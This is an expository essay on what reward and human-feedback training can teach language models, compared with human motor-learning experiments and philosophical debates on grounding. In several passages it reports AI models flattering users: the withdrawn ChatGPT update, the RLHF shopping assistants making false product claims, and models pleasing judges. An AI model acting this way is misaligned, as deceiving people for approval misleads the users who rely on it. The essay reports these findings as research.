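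The type of check determines how much contact with the world this provides. When a computer runs a program the model wrote, the program can crash even if everyone who read it thought it was fine. An answer key is more like pretraining text because it records what somebody worked out earlier, although the reward now depends on the model's own attempt. Both kinds of check miss errors they don't test for. For example, a correct final answer earns full marks even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

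Once a model is in use, its makers can also collect users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down, for a later round of training. Someone who asks for a cake recipe may bake the cake before rating the answer, and Silver and Sutton would count that rating as grounded feedback. But users can also rate the recipe as soon as they have read it, so the data include both results and first impressions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and it later said that a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down had probably contributed to the problem.

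### How much can one reward teach?

Information theory allows a rough comparison of these signals. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely, so a single comparison between two answers carries at most one bit. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If the rater has a 0.69 chance of preferring answer A, the choice carries 0.89 bits on average, and at 0.95 it carries 0.29. A ranking of nine answers covers 36 pairwise comparisons but carries at most 18.5 bits, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, a rater who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C.

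*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts the information in English text at about one bit per character, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. At five characters a word, a 500-word page carries about 2,500 bits. The Oxford Martin article estimates that each token yields about three bits for most of pretraining, so the same page, at roughly 670 tokens, would yield a similar total of about 2,000 bits. Since a human comparison yields at most one bit, matching the information in one page would take at least 2,000 comparisons.

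Pass-or-fail rewards for long tasks are sparser still. A model that reasons at length may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit of feedback, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests about a million for the longest software tasks of 2025. On those tasks, each token of training yields roughly a millionth of the information it yields in pretraining. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts the bits in whole training runs. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, giving at most 320,000 bits, about as much information as 130 pages of text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts, equivalent to about 2,100 pages.

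These are upper limits on what a model could learn, as the Oxford Martin article acknowledges, and much of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a message board. In practice, reinforcement learning works surprisingly fast. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, notes that as few as ten training steps can bring large gains. Its explanation, which its author calls speculative, is that nearly all the bits in pretraining concern things other than the task, whereas the single bit at the end of an attempt records only whether the attempt succeeded. The post adds that this works only if pretraining has already brought the model close to success. A model that had to learn English from pass-or-fail rewards would never receive enough rewards to do so.

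Morris and colleagues have experimental evidence for this. They trained a model with over seven billion weights on school mathematics problems, but allowed training to set only 13 numbers, which together take up 208 bits. The model scored 91 per cent after reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, and 83 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with the same 13 numbers. The paper gives the untrained model's score as 76 per cent in one place and 88 in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but this does not affect the eight-point difference between the two methods. Since 208 bits is about two sentences of English, almost all of the skill must have come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning on this scale could change a habit, such as guessing when unsure, but it could not supply many facts, such as who won which prize.

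Researchers are also trying to get more feedback from each attempt. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) explains that with only a final reward, a model may need many attempts before it becomes clear which steps helped. In distillation, a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each token of the learner's attempt, so the learner gets feedback at every token on how to change its own probabilities. The teacher can be the same model with extra information, such as a hint or the log of the program that checked the answer. *SRPO* (2026), which describes one such method, reports that distillation matches ordinary reinforcement learning in 10 to 100 times fewer training steps. With a teacher that sees the log, an error message can change the model's weights as well as its next reply, provided the teacher interprets the message correctly.

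### Comparing a page with an eyeful

LeCun's calculation about the four-year-old assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries one byte, or eight bits, per second. Measurements support this. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Different types of cell averaged between 6 and 13 bits per second, and the nerve's 100,000 or so fibres carried about 875,000 in total. A human optic nerve has ten times as many fibres, so it would carry roughly ten million bits per second, or less allowing for overlap between neighbouring cells. Zheng and Meister put the nerve's upper limit at 100 million. Even at ten million bits per second, one second of sight carries as much information as 4,000 pages of text.

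Very little of this affects what a person does or remembers. Zheng and Meister calculate that an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute handles ten bits per second. A champion who inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded took in about 12 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about five. These figures count only distinctions that change the outcome of the task (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026), so they include which key the typist hits but not how hard.

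At ten bits per second, a person who never slept would take in about 30 billion bits in a hundred years, which is under four gigabytes. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at three bits each, would take in a thousand times as much. The model therefore gets far more information than a centenarian if we count only what people can act on, although a four-year-old has taken in more raw data than the model.

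The low figure may leave out much of what a body learns. *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (Case Western Reserve University, 2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates. According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning may also involve little information. The brains of kittens reared among vertical stripes adapt to them, but narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 takes only about two bits. However, that example concerns the general statistics of a scene, while a person learning to reach through a prism has to learn how particular commands move a particular arm. People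 could learn from their senses at anywhere from a few bits per second to several million.

Bit counts also leave out what a signal is about and where it came from. A bit from a slipping cup counts the same as a bit from a travel blog, but only the bit from the cup depends on what the learner did.

| Feedback | Source | Density | Direction | Depends on the learner's own acts? | Can the world contradict the learner? |
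|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily feedback | The senses and the state of the body | Continuous; about ten million bits per second from each eye, of which people use very few | Often: how far an action missed, and which way | Yes | Yes, about anything the learner can sense |
| Pretraining | Text that other people wrote | About three bits at every token | Yes: the token the writer used | No | Only through what writers recorded |
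| RLHF | A reward model that predicts people's choices | One score per answer; at most one bit per human comparison | No | Yes | Only if the raters know or check the facts |
| Verifiable rewards | A test, an answer key or a real outcome | At most one bit per pass-or-fail attempt, often after thousands of tokens | No | Yes | Yes, but only on what the check covers |

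## Does reward teach what sensory error teaches?

People can improve a movement whether they see how they missed or only find out that they missed, but they may learn different things from the two kinds of feedback. *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (Izawa and Shadmehr, 2011) tested this by teaching people the same movement with different feedback.

### One reach, three kinds of feedback

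Volunteers held the handle of a robotic arm, under a screen that hid their own arm, and made quick movements through a target ten centimetres away. A cursor represented the hand. Over several hundred reaches, the computer gradually rotated the cursor's path until it ran 8 degrees to the left of the hand's. People then had to aim 8 degrees to the right of the target to send the cursor through it.

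When a reach succeeded, the target exploded on the screen and the score rose by a point. Seven people also saw the cursor throughout each reach. Eleven saw it for only a fifth of a second, as the hand passed the distance at which the target lay. Another seven never saw it while the rotation was on, and could judge their reaches only by the explosions and the score.

All three groups changed their reaches by about the same amount. People who saw the whole path changed theirs by an average of 7.63 degrees, and people who had only the reward by 7.49. The reward-only group's reaches were more scattered, as one would expect of people who had to search for the right direction. People in that group succeeded 76 per cent of the time, compared with more than 95 per cent for those who saw the whole path.

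Izawa and Shadmehr then tested where people thought their hands were. After a reach with no cursor, the robot returned the right hand to the start, and the person pointed with the left hand to where the right had crossed the target area. Compared with before training, people who had learned from the full cursor placed their hand 8.8 degrees to the left of its true position. The reward-only group's judgements did not change significantly, and the endpoint group's changed by an intermediate amount. Seven people are too few to rule out a small change, but the gap between the groups was large.

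So the people with the richest feedback ended up with a false belief about their own hand, because the experimenters had rigged the cursor and the learners' predictions adapted to it. Outside the laboratory, people usually see their hands accurately, and the same process keeps their predictions accurate.

People who learned from reward alone also applied less of their correction to targets in other directions. This was found in a separate test, in which 27 people practised on a target straight ahead and then reached for targets up to 30 degrees to either side, with no cursor or explosions. Within the endpoint group, people whose learning spread more widely also tended to misjudge where their hands were by more, which is what we would expect if both effects come from the same process.

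### A model in two parts

Izawa and Shadmehr's explanation is that people learn in two ways at once. The forward model keeps an estimate of the rotation and corrects it after each reach:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (seen position − predicted position)

K, the Kalman gain, is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the view of the cursor gets less reliable. If the cursor appears 2 degrees from where the person expected it and K is 0.25, the estimate moves by half a degree. The other part, the action selector, learns from the difference between received and expected reward. It keeps changes of aim that brought more reward than expected, and it doesn't need an estimate of where the hand went. The reach depends on both parts, plus some random variation that serves as a search.

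In the fitted model, sensory error accounts for 7.82 degrees of the full-cursor group's correction and reward accounts for 0.26. For the endpoint group, the figures are 4.53 and 3.33. Izawa and Shadmehr set K to zero for the reward-only group, so reward had to account for all of that group's correction. The pointing test is therefore better evidence for the two-part account than the fit.

### When reward-only learners did better

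*Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations* (Kunavar, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison, with eight people in each group and a sudden 30-degree rotation. Before each reach, an arrow on the screen showed the rotation's direction. When the rotation was removed without warning, all the groups missed by similar amounts, so they had all learned to compensate. When a straight line replaced the arrow to signal that the rotation was gone, people who had learned with the full cursor still set off well to one side. The endpoint and reward-only groups set off much straighter, but still slightly to one side.

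Kunavar and colleagues then switched the direction of the rotation at random for 100 reaches, while an arrow still showed which direction to expect. The endpoint and reward-only groups coped easily. The full-cursor group set off in the wrong direction and had to curve back, even though they had already practised both rotations. Kunavar and colleagues suggest that reward learners used a conscious strategy, such as aiming left when the arrow points right, which they could change from one reach to the next. A forward model changes automatically and cannot switch so fast.

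The arrows made that strategy possible, so the result does not show that reward-only learners cope better with unannounced change. People who saw the cursor could also steer onto the target in mid-reach, so they had less reason to plan. The endpoint group saw the size and direction of every miss but behaved like the reward-only group. The full-cursor group may therefore have behaved differently more because they saw the cursor during the movement than because their errors had a direction.

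### How separate are the two kinds of learning?

Later experiments show that missing a target affects how much people learn from a sensory error. Tsay, Haith and colleagues (2022), in *Interactions between sensory prediction error and task error during implicit motor learning*, moved the target just after people began to reach, so that they missed even though the cursor went where they expected. This produced no automatic correction on the next reach. But when the cursor also veered 4 degrees off course, moving the target onto the cursor reduced the automatic correction by 13 per cent, and moving it beyond the cursor reduced it by 33 per cent. Some of the reduction was probably due to distraction, because merely flickering the target also weakened the learning.

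Buggeln, Muscara and colleagues (2026) found in *Successful reinforcement history suppresses explicit and implicit error corrections* that people rewarded on about 68 per cent of their reaches corrected a visible miss less than people rewarded on 18 per cent. The difference disappeared when participants were told to ignore the cursor and always aim at the centre of the target, so it probably came from deliberate corrections. However, whether the previous reach was rewarded did affect involuntary corrections.

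One study appears to contradict Izawa and Shadmehr. People reaching with an unseen hand for a visible target miss by about four centimetres, each in their own consistent direction. In *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward*, Kuling, de Brouwer and colleagues (2018) found that a target which turned green on success corrected this error about as well as a visible cursor did, and that both corrections faded once the feedback stopped. They conclude that reward temporarily realigned vision with the felt position of the hand. However, they measured where people put their hands, not where people thought their hands were, so a change in aim could also explain the result.

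Researchers also disagree about whether people correct their movements by updating a forward model. In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) gave people mirror-reversed feedback, under which the usual correction makes an error bigger. People's automatic corrections did increase their errors, in a pattern that fitted direct adjustment of movements better than planning with an updated forward model. Hadjiosif and colleagues still accept that people use forward models to keep track of the body. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people push on a fixed handle to move a cursor. People adapted although their hands never moved, which suggests that a prediction based on the motor command contributes. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of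 proprioceptive re-alignment* proposes instead that a shift in the felt position of the hand drives the learning, but acknowledges that its evidence is correlational.

In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) gradually rotated the cursor while delaying it by a second and a half, a delay that almost eliminates automatic recalibration. When later told to reach straight for the target, people still missed by 10 to 14 degrees. They missed by more if they had heard beforehand that repeated movements drift, and by less if they had heard about the rotation. Wang and colleagues conclude that people can change their aim without knowing it, partly because they mistake an outside disturbance for a bias of their own. Equating reward learning with conscious strategy, as Kunavar and colleagues do, is therefore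 too simple, but the distinction between choosing a movement and carrying it out still holds.

### Does further training change what a model represents?

If a language model resembled the reward-only group, training on preferences and rewards would change which answers it gives but leave its representation of the world from pretraining mostly unchanged. The reaching experiments suggest this hypothesis but don't prove it for language models. Testing it would require comparing models before and after that training.

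As a model reads a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the hidden state whether the sentence is true. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this and other methods to compare pretrained versions of two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with versions that had further training.

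Researchers tested where a model stores a fact by giving it a false sentence, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replacing one piece of its hidden state with the matching piece from a true sentence, "The city of Paris is in France". If the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true", that piece carried relevant knowledge. In Llama, the important pieces were in almost the same places before and after further training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher.

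Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for false sentences from the average for true ones to get a "truthfulness direction". A probe built from the pretrained Llama's direction classified the fully trained model's hidden states for sentences about cities with 96 per cent accuracy. A probe built from the fully trained model's own direction reached 95 per cent. Across six subjects, the two probes' accuracy never differed by more than four points. A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so they also tested whether adding the direction to the hidden states changed the model's answers. The pretrained model's direction flipped the fully trained model's true-or-false answers about as well as the fully trained model's own direction did.

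The pretrained model's "refusal direction", by contrast, transferred poorly. Adding it to the trained model made that model refuse only 8 per cent of the harmless requests in the test, while adding the trained model's own direction made it refuse all of them. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, since the training changed whether the model answers much more than how it distinguishes true from false. But the trained models had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewards. Further training had also added new representations of facts, since pieces of hidden state from the pretrained model worked in the trained one, but often not the other way round. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) also reports that each preference-training method it compared left its own pattern of internal changes.

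Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of RLHF more closely in *Machine Bullshit*. They tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The assistant had information that a product had the feature the customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. With no information, the assistant claimed the product had the feature 20.9 per cent of the time before RLHF and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent.

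Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions and used the probabilities of the answers as a measure of internal belief. They concluded that RLHF had made the models "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had confused them about it. Similarly, the people who learned to reach from reward alone changed their actions but not their judgement of where their hand was. But answer probabilities are themselves a kind of answer, so they are less direct evidence of what happens inside a model than Du and colleagues' probes.

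### New abilities or better choices?

A similar dispute concerns verifiable rewards. Researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improves the score for a single attempt, but that the pretrained model catches up with enough attempts. This suggests that the training mainly makes a model produce solutions it could already find more often. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to the problems a model always fails, since there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

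In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual tokens responsible for the improvement from reinforcement learning. On 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for schools, a pretrained model with four billion weights solved 10 per cent on a single attempt, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3 per cent. They then let the pretrained model write, but substituted the trained copy's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens in this way raised the score to 18.4 per cent, recovering nine-tenths of the gain. Just making the pretrained model start with "Alright", as the trained copy did, produced about a third of the gain.

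The pretrained model could therefore write most of a solution once something else made a few decisions for it. But making those decisions well takes skill. On one problem, the trained copy checked for an overlap between two families of solutions that the pretrained model had missed. Zhang and colleagues also tried making the pretrained model favour its own most likely solutions more strongly, but this gave no consistent gain on these problems. So reinforcement learning had done more than amplify existing preferences. It had also narrowed the range of solutions. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained copy alone solved 61.4 per cent of the problems, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 per cent.

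Pass@k can also overstate a pretrained model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so over hundreds of attempts some bad reasoning will produce the right answer. According to *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), Wen and colleagues checked the intermediate steps and reported that reinforcement learning did expand what models could do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* also argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its starting limits. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding final answers does not ensure that a model's written reasoning affects its answer.

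### Where the parallel fails

A language model has already learned from prediction errors in pretraining, much as the reachers who received only reward had a lifetime of sensory learning. But the language model learned to predict text, while a reacher's forward model predicts the results of the reacher's own movements. Even if reward training left the language model's representations intact, any mistakes from pretraining would remain.

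The brain may also separate the two kinds of learning in a way that a language model does not. Izawa and Shadmehr link sensory learning to the cerebellum and reward learning to the basal ganglia, though they allow that both signals might converge on one structure. In a language model, reward training can change any weight that is not frozen. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that RLHF is therefore not a detachable filter, since it updates the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills.

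Further training can overwrite a fact. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on false statements until every model asserted them. A probe showed that some models still represented the true fact more strongly than the false claim, while in others the false claim had replaced it. The models were trained on example text, not rewards, but the result shows that what a model asserts can change whether or not what it represents changes too.

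The two cases also differ in scale. Izawa and Shadmehr's volunteers made roughly 500 reaches to learn a correction of 8 degrees, whereas a language model may make millions of attempts. Rewards that don't change a forward model in an afternoon might change it over a much longer period. A closer equivalent of the reaching experiment would train one copy of a pretrained model on rewards alone and another to predict the results of its own actions. Once both performed equally well, it would compare what each represented.

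## Can human approval connect a model's words to the world?

When researchers say that a model represents Seattle, they assume that something inside it is about the city and not just the word "Seattle". A probe can't establish this, because a pattern that separates true sentences from false ones might reflect only how people tend to write each kind. Philosophers were arguing about what would establish it long before language models, and some now think that human feedback connects a model's words to the world.

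### The dictionary problem

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words. He thought an adult might just manage it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world, as cryptologists have with ancient languages, but that it was impossible for someone with no first language. He believed a purely symbolic AI program, which manipulates symbols according to rules about their shapes, was in the same position as the learner with no first language. People could find meaning in the program's output, but the meaning would come from their heads, as it does with the marks in a book.

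His remedy was to connect some words to the senses. A learner that sees many horses, mules and donkeys can work out which features distinguish the horses, and "horse" then names whatever has those features. Once enough words are connected this way, the learner can get the rest from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a description what a zebra is.

Language models have done far more with text alone than the dictionary example suggests. In *Language writ large*, a written dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2025) says this surprised him, but he still denies that the model understands anything, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. People can also learn words indirectly, through descriptions, but he thinks this depends on direct grounding. Instead of testing conversation alone, he would test whether a robot can also deal with the things it talks about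 as a person would.

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a dialogue on Harnad's blog, an anonymous correspondent objected that language models are grounded at second hand, just as blind people know about the visual world from what sighted people say. The comparison is limited because blind people touch, hear and move among things. They have connected thousands of words to the world directly, and they can use those words to understand what they hear about colours. A model trained only on text has no directly connected words to start from.

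### Two conditions for being about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model doesn't need a body to connect its words to the world. The vectors in the title are the lists of numbers that language models use in place of Harnad's symbols. They first posted the paper in April 2023, and a journal published the final version in February 2026. The paper starts by separating five things that people call grounding.

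| Sense of "grounding" | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements, such as stroking a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The meaning that two speakers settle on in conversation |
| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs |

Only referential grounding gets the learner out of the dictionary. The others connect one representation to another, and so leave open what the second one is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to Harnad's remedy too, since something has to make a stored image of a horse an image of horses. Harnad had himself written that such an image no more means a horse than a camera's picture does, but he saw no difficulty in its connection to horses, which was simply one of cause and effect. So both sides think causes matter, and they disagree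 about whether the causes have to pass through the learner's own senses. (Not everyone sets the other senses aside. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) concentrates on how referential and relational grounding fit together.)

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding, drawn from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain meaning through function.

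The first condition is that the internal state carries information about the thing through some chain of causes. Smoke carries information about fire in this way, but it doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it. The second condition is therefore a history of selection for carrying that information, which gives the state a function it can fail to perform. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping kept earlier animals alive, so a heart that stops is failing to perform its function. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so when an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

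Text can meet the first condition through its authors. People who have met dogs write about them, and their sentences partly reflect what dogs are like. This link is indirect, but most people also have only an indirect link to enriched uranium and can still talk about it.

Selection is harder to find, because in pretraining a model's success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers only for truthfulness, and training makes the more truthful answers more likely. This strengthens the internal states that helped produce those answers. Success now depends on how things are in the world, so on this theory the states acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

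Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes connect a model's words to the world. Researchers trained a network only to predict moves from written records of Othello, a board game, and it developed internal states that tracked the position of the pieces. When they altered those states as if one piece had changed sides, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. But Othello has strict rules and a small board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining alone to work only in limited domains.

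The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that training on human feedback is a fairly marginal procedure and could hardly determine whether a model's words have meaning, since pretraining produces most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is has no bearing on whether its states mean anything, since even simple animals have states that represent things and a complex machine might not.

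Du and colleagues' results make Grindrod's worry harder to dismiss, because they suggest that further training preserves the pattern separating true from false sentences but doesn't create it. Preserving it could be enough to give the pattern a function, because in this theory a trait's function explains why it persists. But the pattern must then have survived because it helped the model give accurate answers, not just because nothing in the training disturbed it, and we can't determine from the probes which of these happened.

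### Why a body is neither necessary nor sufficient

If a model trained only on text can meet both conditions, a body isn't necessary for referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière use SayCan, a 2022 robot system, to argue that a body isn't sufficient either. Its language model broke a spoken request into simple steps, and a separate controller carried them out. The language model wasn't trained on the robot's successes and failures, so connecting it to the robot didn't change what its internal states were about. Training on pictures doesn't guarantee grounding either. CLIP is a network trained to match photographs with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training selects for anything beyond matching.

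Some later robots are different. Coelho Mollo and Millière, discussing the paper on the Brains Blog in 2026, point to Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models train on images, language, the robot's joint positions and records of its actions. Some of their internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that succeed, which gives those states a function tied to the physical world. On this view, that function depends on whether the results of acting affect the training.

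They also say that a model's states may be about things people have no concepts for. Training might select for any feature of the world that helps with prediction or reward, even if people have no word for it.

### About the world or about the rater?

The judges in the simplified example compare answers only for truthfulness. Real raters can only choose the answer they believe is truer, and they may also choose the one they like better. The argument is weakest here, because their choices can favor answers they agree with over answers that are true.

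Suppose raters compare "The capital of France is Paris" with "The capital of France is Lyon". Nearly all of them pick the first sentence, which is true and which they believe. The model could reach the answer "Paris" from an internal state that carries information about which city is the capital, or from one that carries information about which city people think is the capital. Both earn the same reward, so this part of the training favours neither.

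Next, the raters compare two answers about whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. One answer says yes, and the other correctly says that the wall is far too narrow. If eight raters in ten believe the popular story and vote accordingly, the reward model learns that "yes" wins with a probability of 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the false answer then scores ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, higher than the true one. A state that tracks popular opinion now receives more reward than one that tracks the facts. Across both questions, opinion better explains which states survive. This problem has also appeared in experiments, where models learned to please their judges.

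Coelho Mollo and Millière can partly answer this. They limit their claim to subjects where training has emphasised factual accuracy, and they think philosophers worry too much about pinning down exactly what a state represents. Similar uncertainties arise in biology. A frog will snap at a small pellet as well as a fly, and philosophers have long disputed whether the cells responsible represent flies or just small dark moving things.

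But a frog that keeps mistaking pellets for flies goes hungry, whereas a model that repeats the story about the Great Wall gets a reward. To remove this difference, someone has to penalize the model's mistake, for example by having raters look up the answer before they vote. A verifiable reward does the same where a reliable answer key exists. Human approval can therefore select for facts to the extent that the raters' choices depend on them. It works well for the capital of France, but badly for anything that most raters have wrong and don't check.

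Raters who are wrong about the Great Wall still have a belief about it, so a model state that tracks their belief is also, indirectly, about the wall. Their misconception is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that approval gives a model's states the function of being right than to the claim that the model's words refer.

### Borrowed contact

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects some internal states over others, but thinks it selects them for the wrong thing. A frog eats when it detects flies and goes hungry when it strikes at shadows, so it bears the consequences of its own detections. In RLHF, the rater has contact with the world, while the model gets a score for its text. Even when the rater assesses factual accuracy, the model receives only a judgement about that text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world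 is derived from the rater's.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept most of that. They admit that a model depends on people for its links to the world, but they distinguish how a state came to have meaning from whether it has any. Someone who has only read about uranium also gets their connection to it from other people.

Cojocariu also objects that something can have causes in the world without responding to it. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly leaves, but a model can write about fire when nothing is burning. He imagines settlers on Mars who have brought a model trained on Earth. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a vacuum that would kill them. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

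The advice would be deadly only because it is about going outside. The example shows that a model's information can be badly out of date, which can make its statements false without stopping its words from referring to things. Constant responsiveness is also too strict a requirement for words in general, since nobody's thoughts about Aristotle change with what Aristotle is doing.

Cojocariu would answer that people have a foundation the model lacks. A child meets cats, learns to attach "cat" to those meetings, and only later uses the word in general statements such as "cats are mammals". He thinks learning has to happen in this order, so a system that begins with general statements can't add the meetings afterward. He therefore agrees that adding a camera wouldn't be enough, because he thinks the learner needs a history of successive encounters with things that concern it. His account is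 a fair description of how children learn their first words, but he gives no experiment to show that this is the only way words can come to refer to things.

### Does meaning need a stake in staying alive?

Cojocariu goes further than the idea that things have to concern the learner, and argues that only the purposes of a creature with a body, for which mistakes can be fatal, can give a state meaning. A language model is in no such danger when it invents a Pulitzer Prize. Active inference encourages a view similar to Cojocariu's because it starts from what an organism needs to stay alive.

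Survival explains why a frog's cells have their function, but people learn most words without any threat to their lives. A child who calls a donkey a horse gets corrected, not injured. Cojocariu says the norms of human language grew out of activities where mistakes mattered, such as giving warnings and using tools. That may be so, but a language model learns from the language those activities shaped, so he also needs to explain why the norms can pass from parent to child but not from text to model.

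In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state must have been selected because the information it carried helped the system persist or reproduce. In a language model, patterns of weights can persist, since training keeps the ones that help and overwrites others, though the model as a whole has nothing to lose. Whether this is enough depends on whether the state itself has to survive or the creature that has it. Teleosemantics was worked out using animals, where the two usually survive together.

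Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, had the opposite worry, that the conditions are too easy to meet. He asked how a language model differs from a simple controller, such as one that holds a car at a steady speed, since engineers also adjust the controller until it behaves successfully. The theory may have to allow that the controller represents the car's speed. That wouldn't imply that the controller understands speed, because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system with meaningful states understands anything. They say that the cells that detect edges represent edges without knowing anything about them.

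### Can words refer through their history alone?

In a 2024 paper in *Computational Linguistics*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen proposed a simpler way to connect a model's words to the world, one that doesn't depend on raters. They argued that words refer through their history of use, and that a model's words have such a history because they come from human text. In their example, a man called Luke reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, and Luke knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but he has still talked about Peano.

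They also used a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. On a distant planet called Twin Earth, the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water". Even before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Speakers on both planets have the same beliefs, so the difference must come from which liquid their communities have been using the word for.

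Ostertag's reply in the same journal, *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues that this explains less than it seems to. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there was no XYZ around. It can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water anyone has named also contained oxygen. Appealing to experts doesn't help, since chemists use "water" for slightly different things, depending on whether they want a warm bath for a flask or a sample for a delicate measurement.

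Ostertag points out that the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the historical view, also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Ostertag sees no obstacle in principle to language models' words referring if the models can have such intentions or if reference doesn't require them, but he doubts that either is the case.

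The selection condition could partly connect a model's words to the world without intentions. Suppose that training rewards a model for saying that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius and puts out most fires. Oxygen boils at −183 degrees and feeds fires. A state that carried information about oxygen would produce the wrong answers, so training would favour a state that carries information about water. But the argument then depends again on the raters, who would have to know the relevant chemistry.

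### Pavlick's case for leaving the question open

In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) argues that we can't yet justifiably rule out that text-only models grasp meaning, because experts disagree about how much grounding matters to meaning even in people. She doesn't try to prove that these models do grasp it.

According to one respectable theory, a word's meaning comes mainly from its role in thinking and inference. For example, the phrase "the first baby born on 1 July 2037" makes sense even though it doesn't refer to anyone yet. In a study of children's idea of a raccoon, no change to the animal's observable properties seemed to alter their beliefs about what made it a raccoon. If meaning works this way, the important question is how a model's internal concepts relate to one another, which researchers can investigate.

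Pavlick's other argument is about chains of speakers. She mentions her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, whom almost none of her readers can have met. They can now refer to Jean Pavlick because they got the name from someone who knows her. A language model that reads the name is one more link in the chain. This is close to Mandelkern and Linzen's position, so Ostertag's objection applies to it as well, but not to the theory based on inference.

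She advises testing whether models with and without grounding differ measurably. A fair test is hard because most tests compare a text-only model with people, who differ from it in many other respects. It would need two models trained on the same language, only one of which also receives other input. Her laboratory tried this with the language of cooking videos and found no difference, but she does not count this as evidence for her view, because her team may have combined the words and the video badly.

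### A word can refer and the sentence still be false

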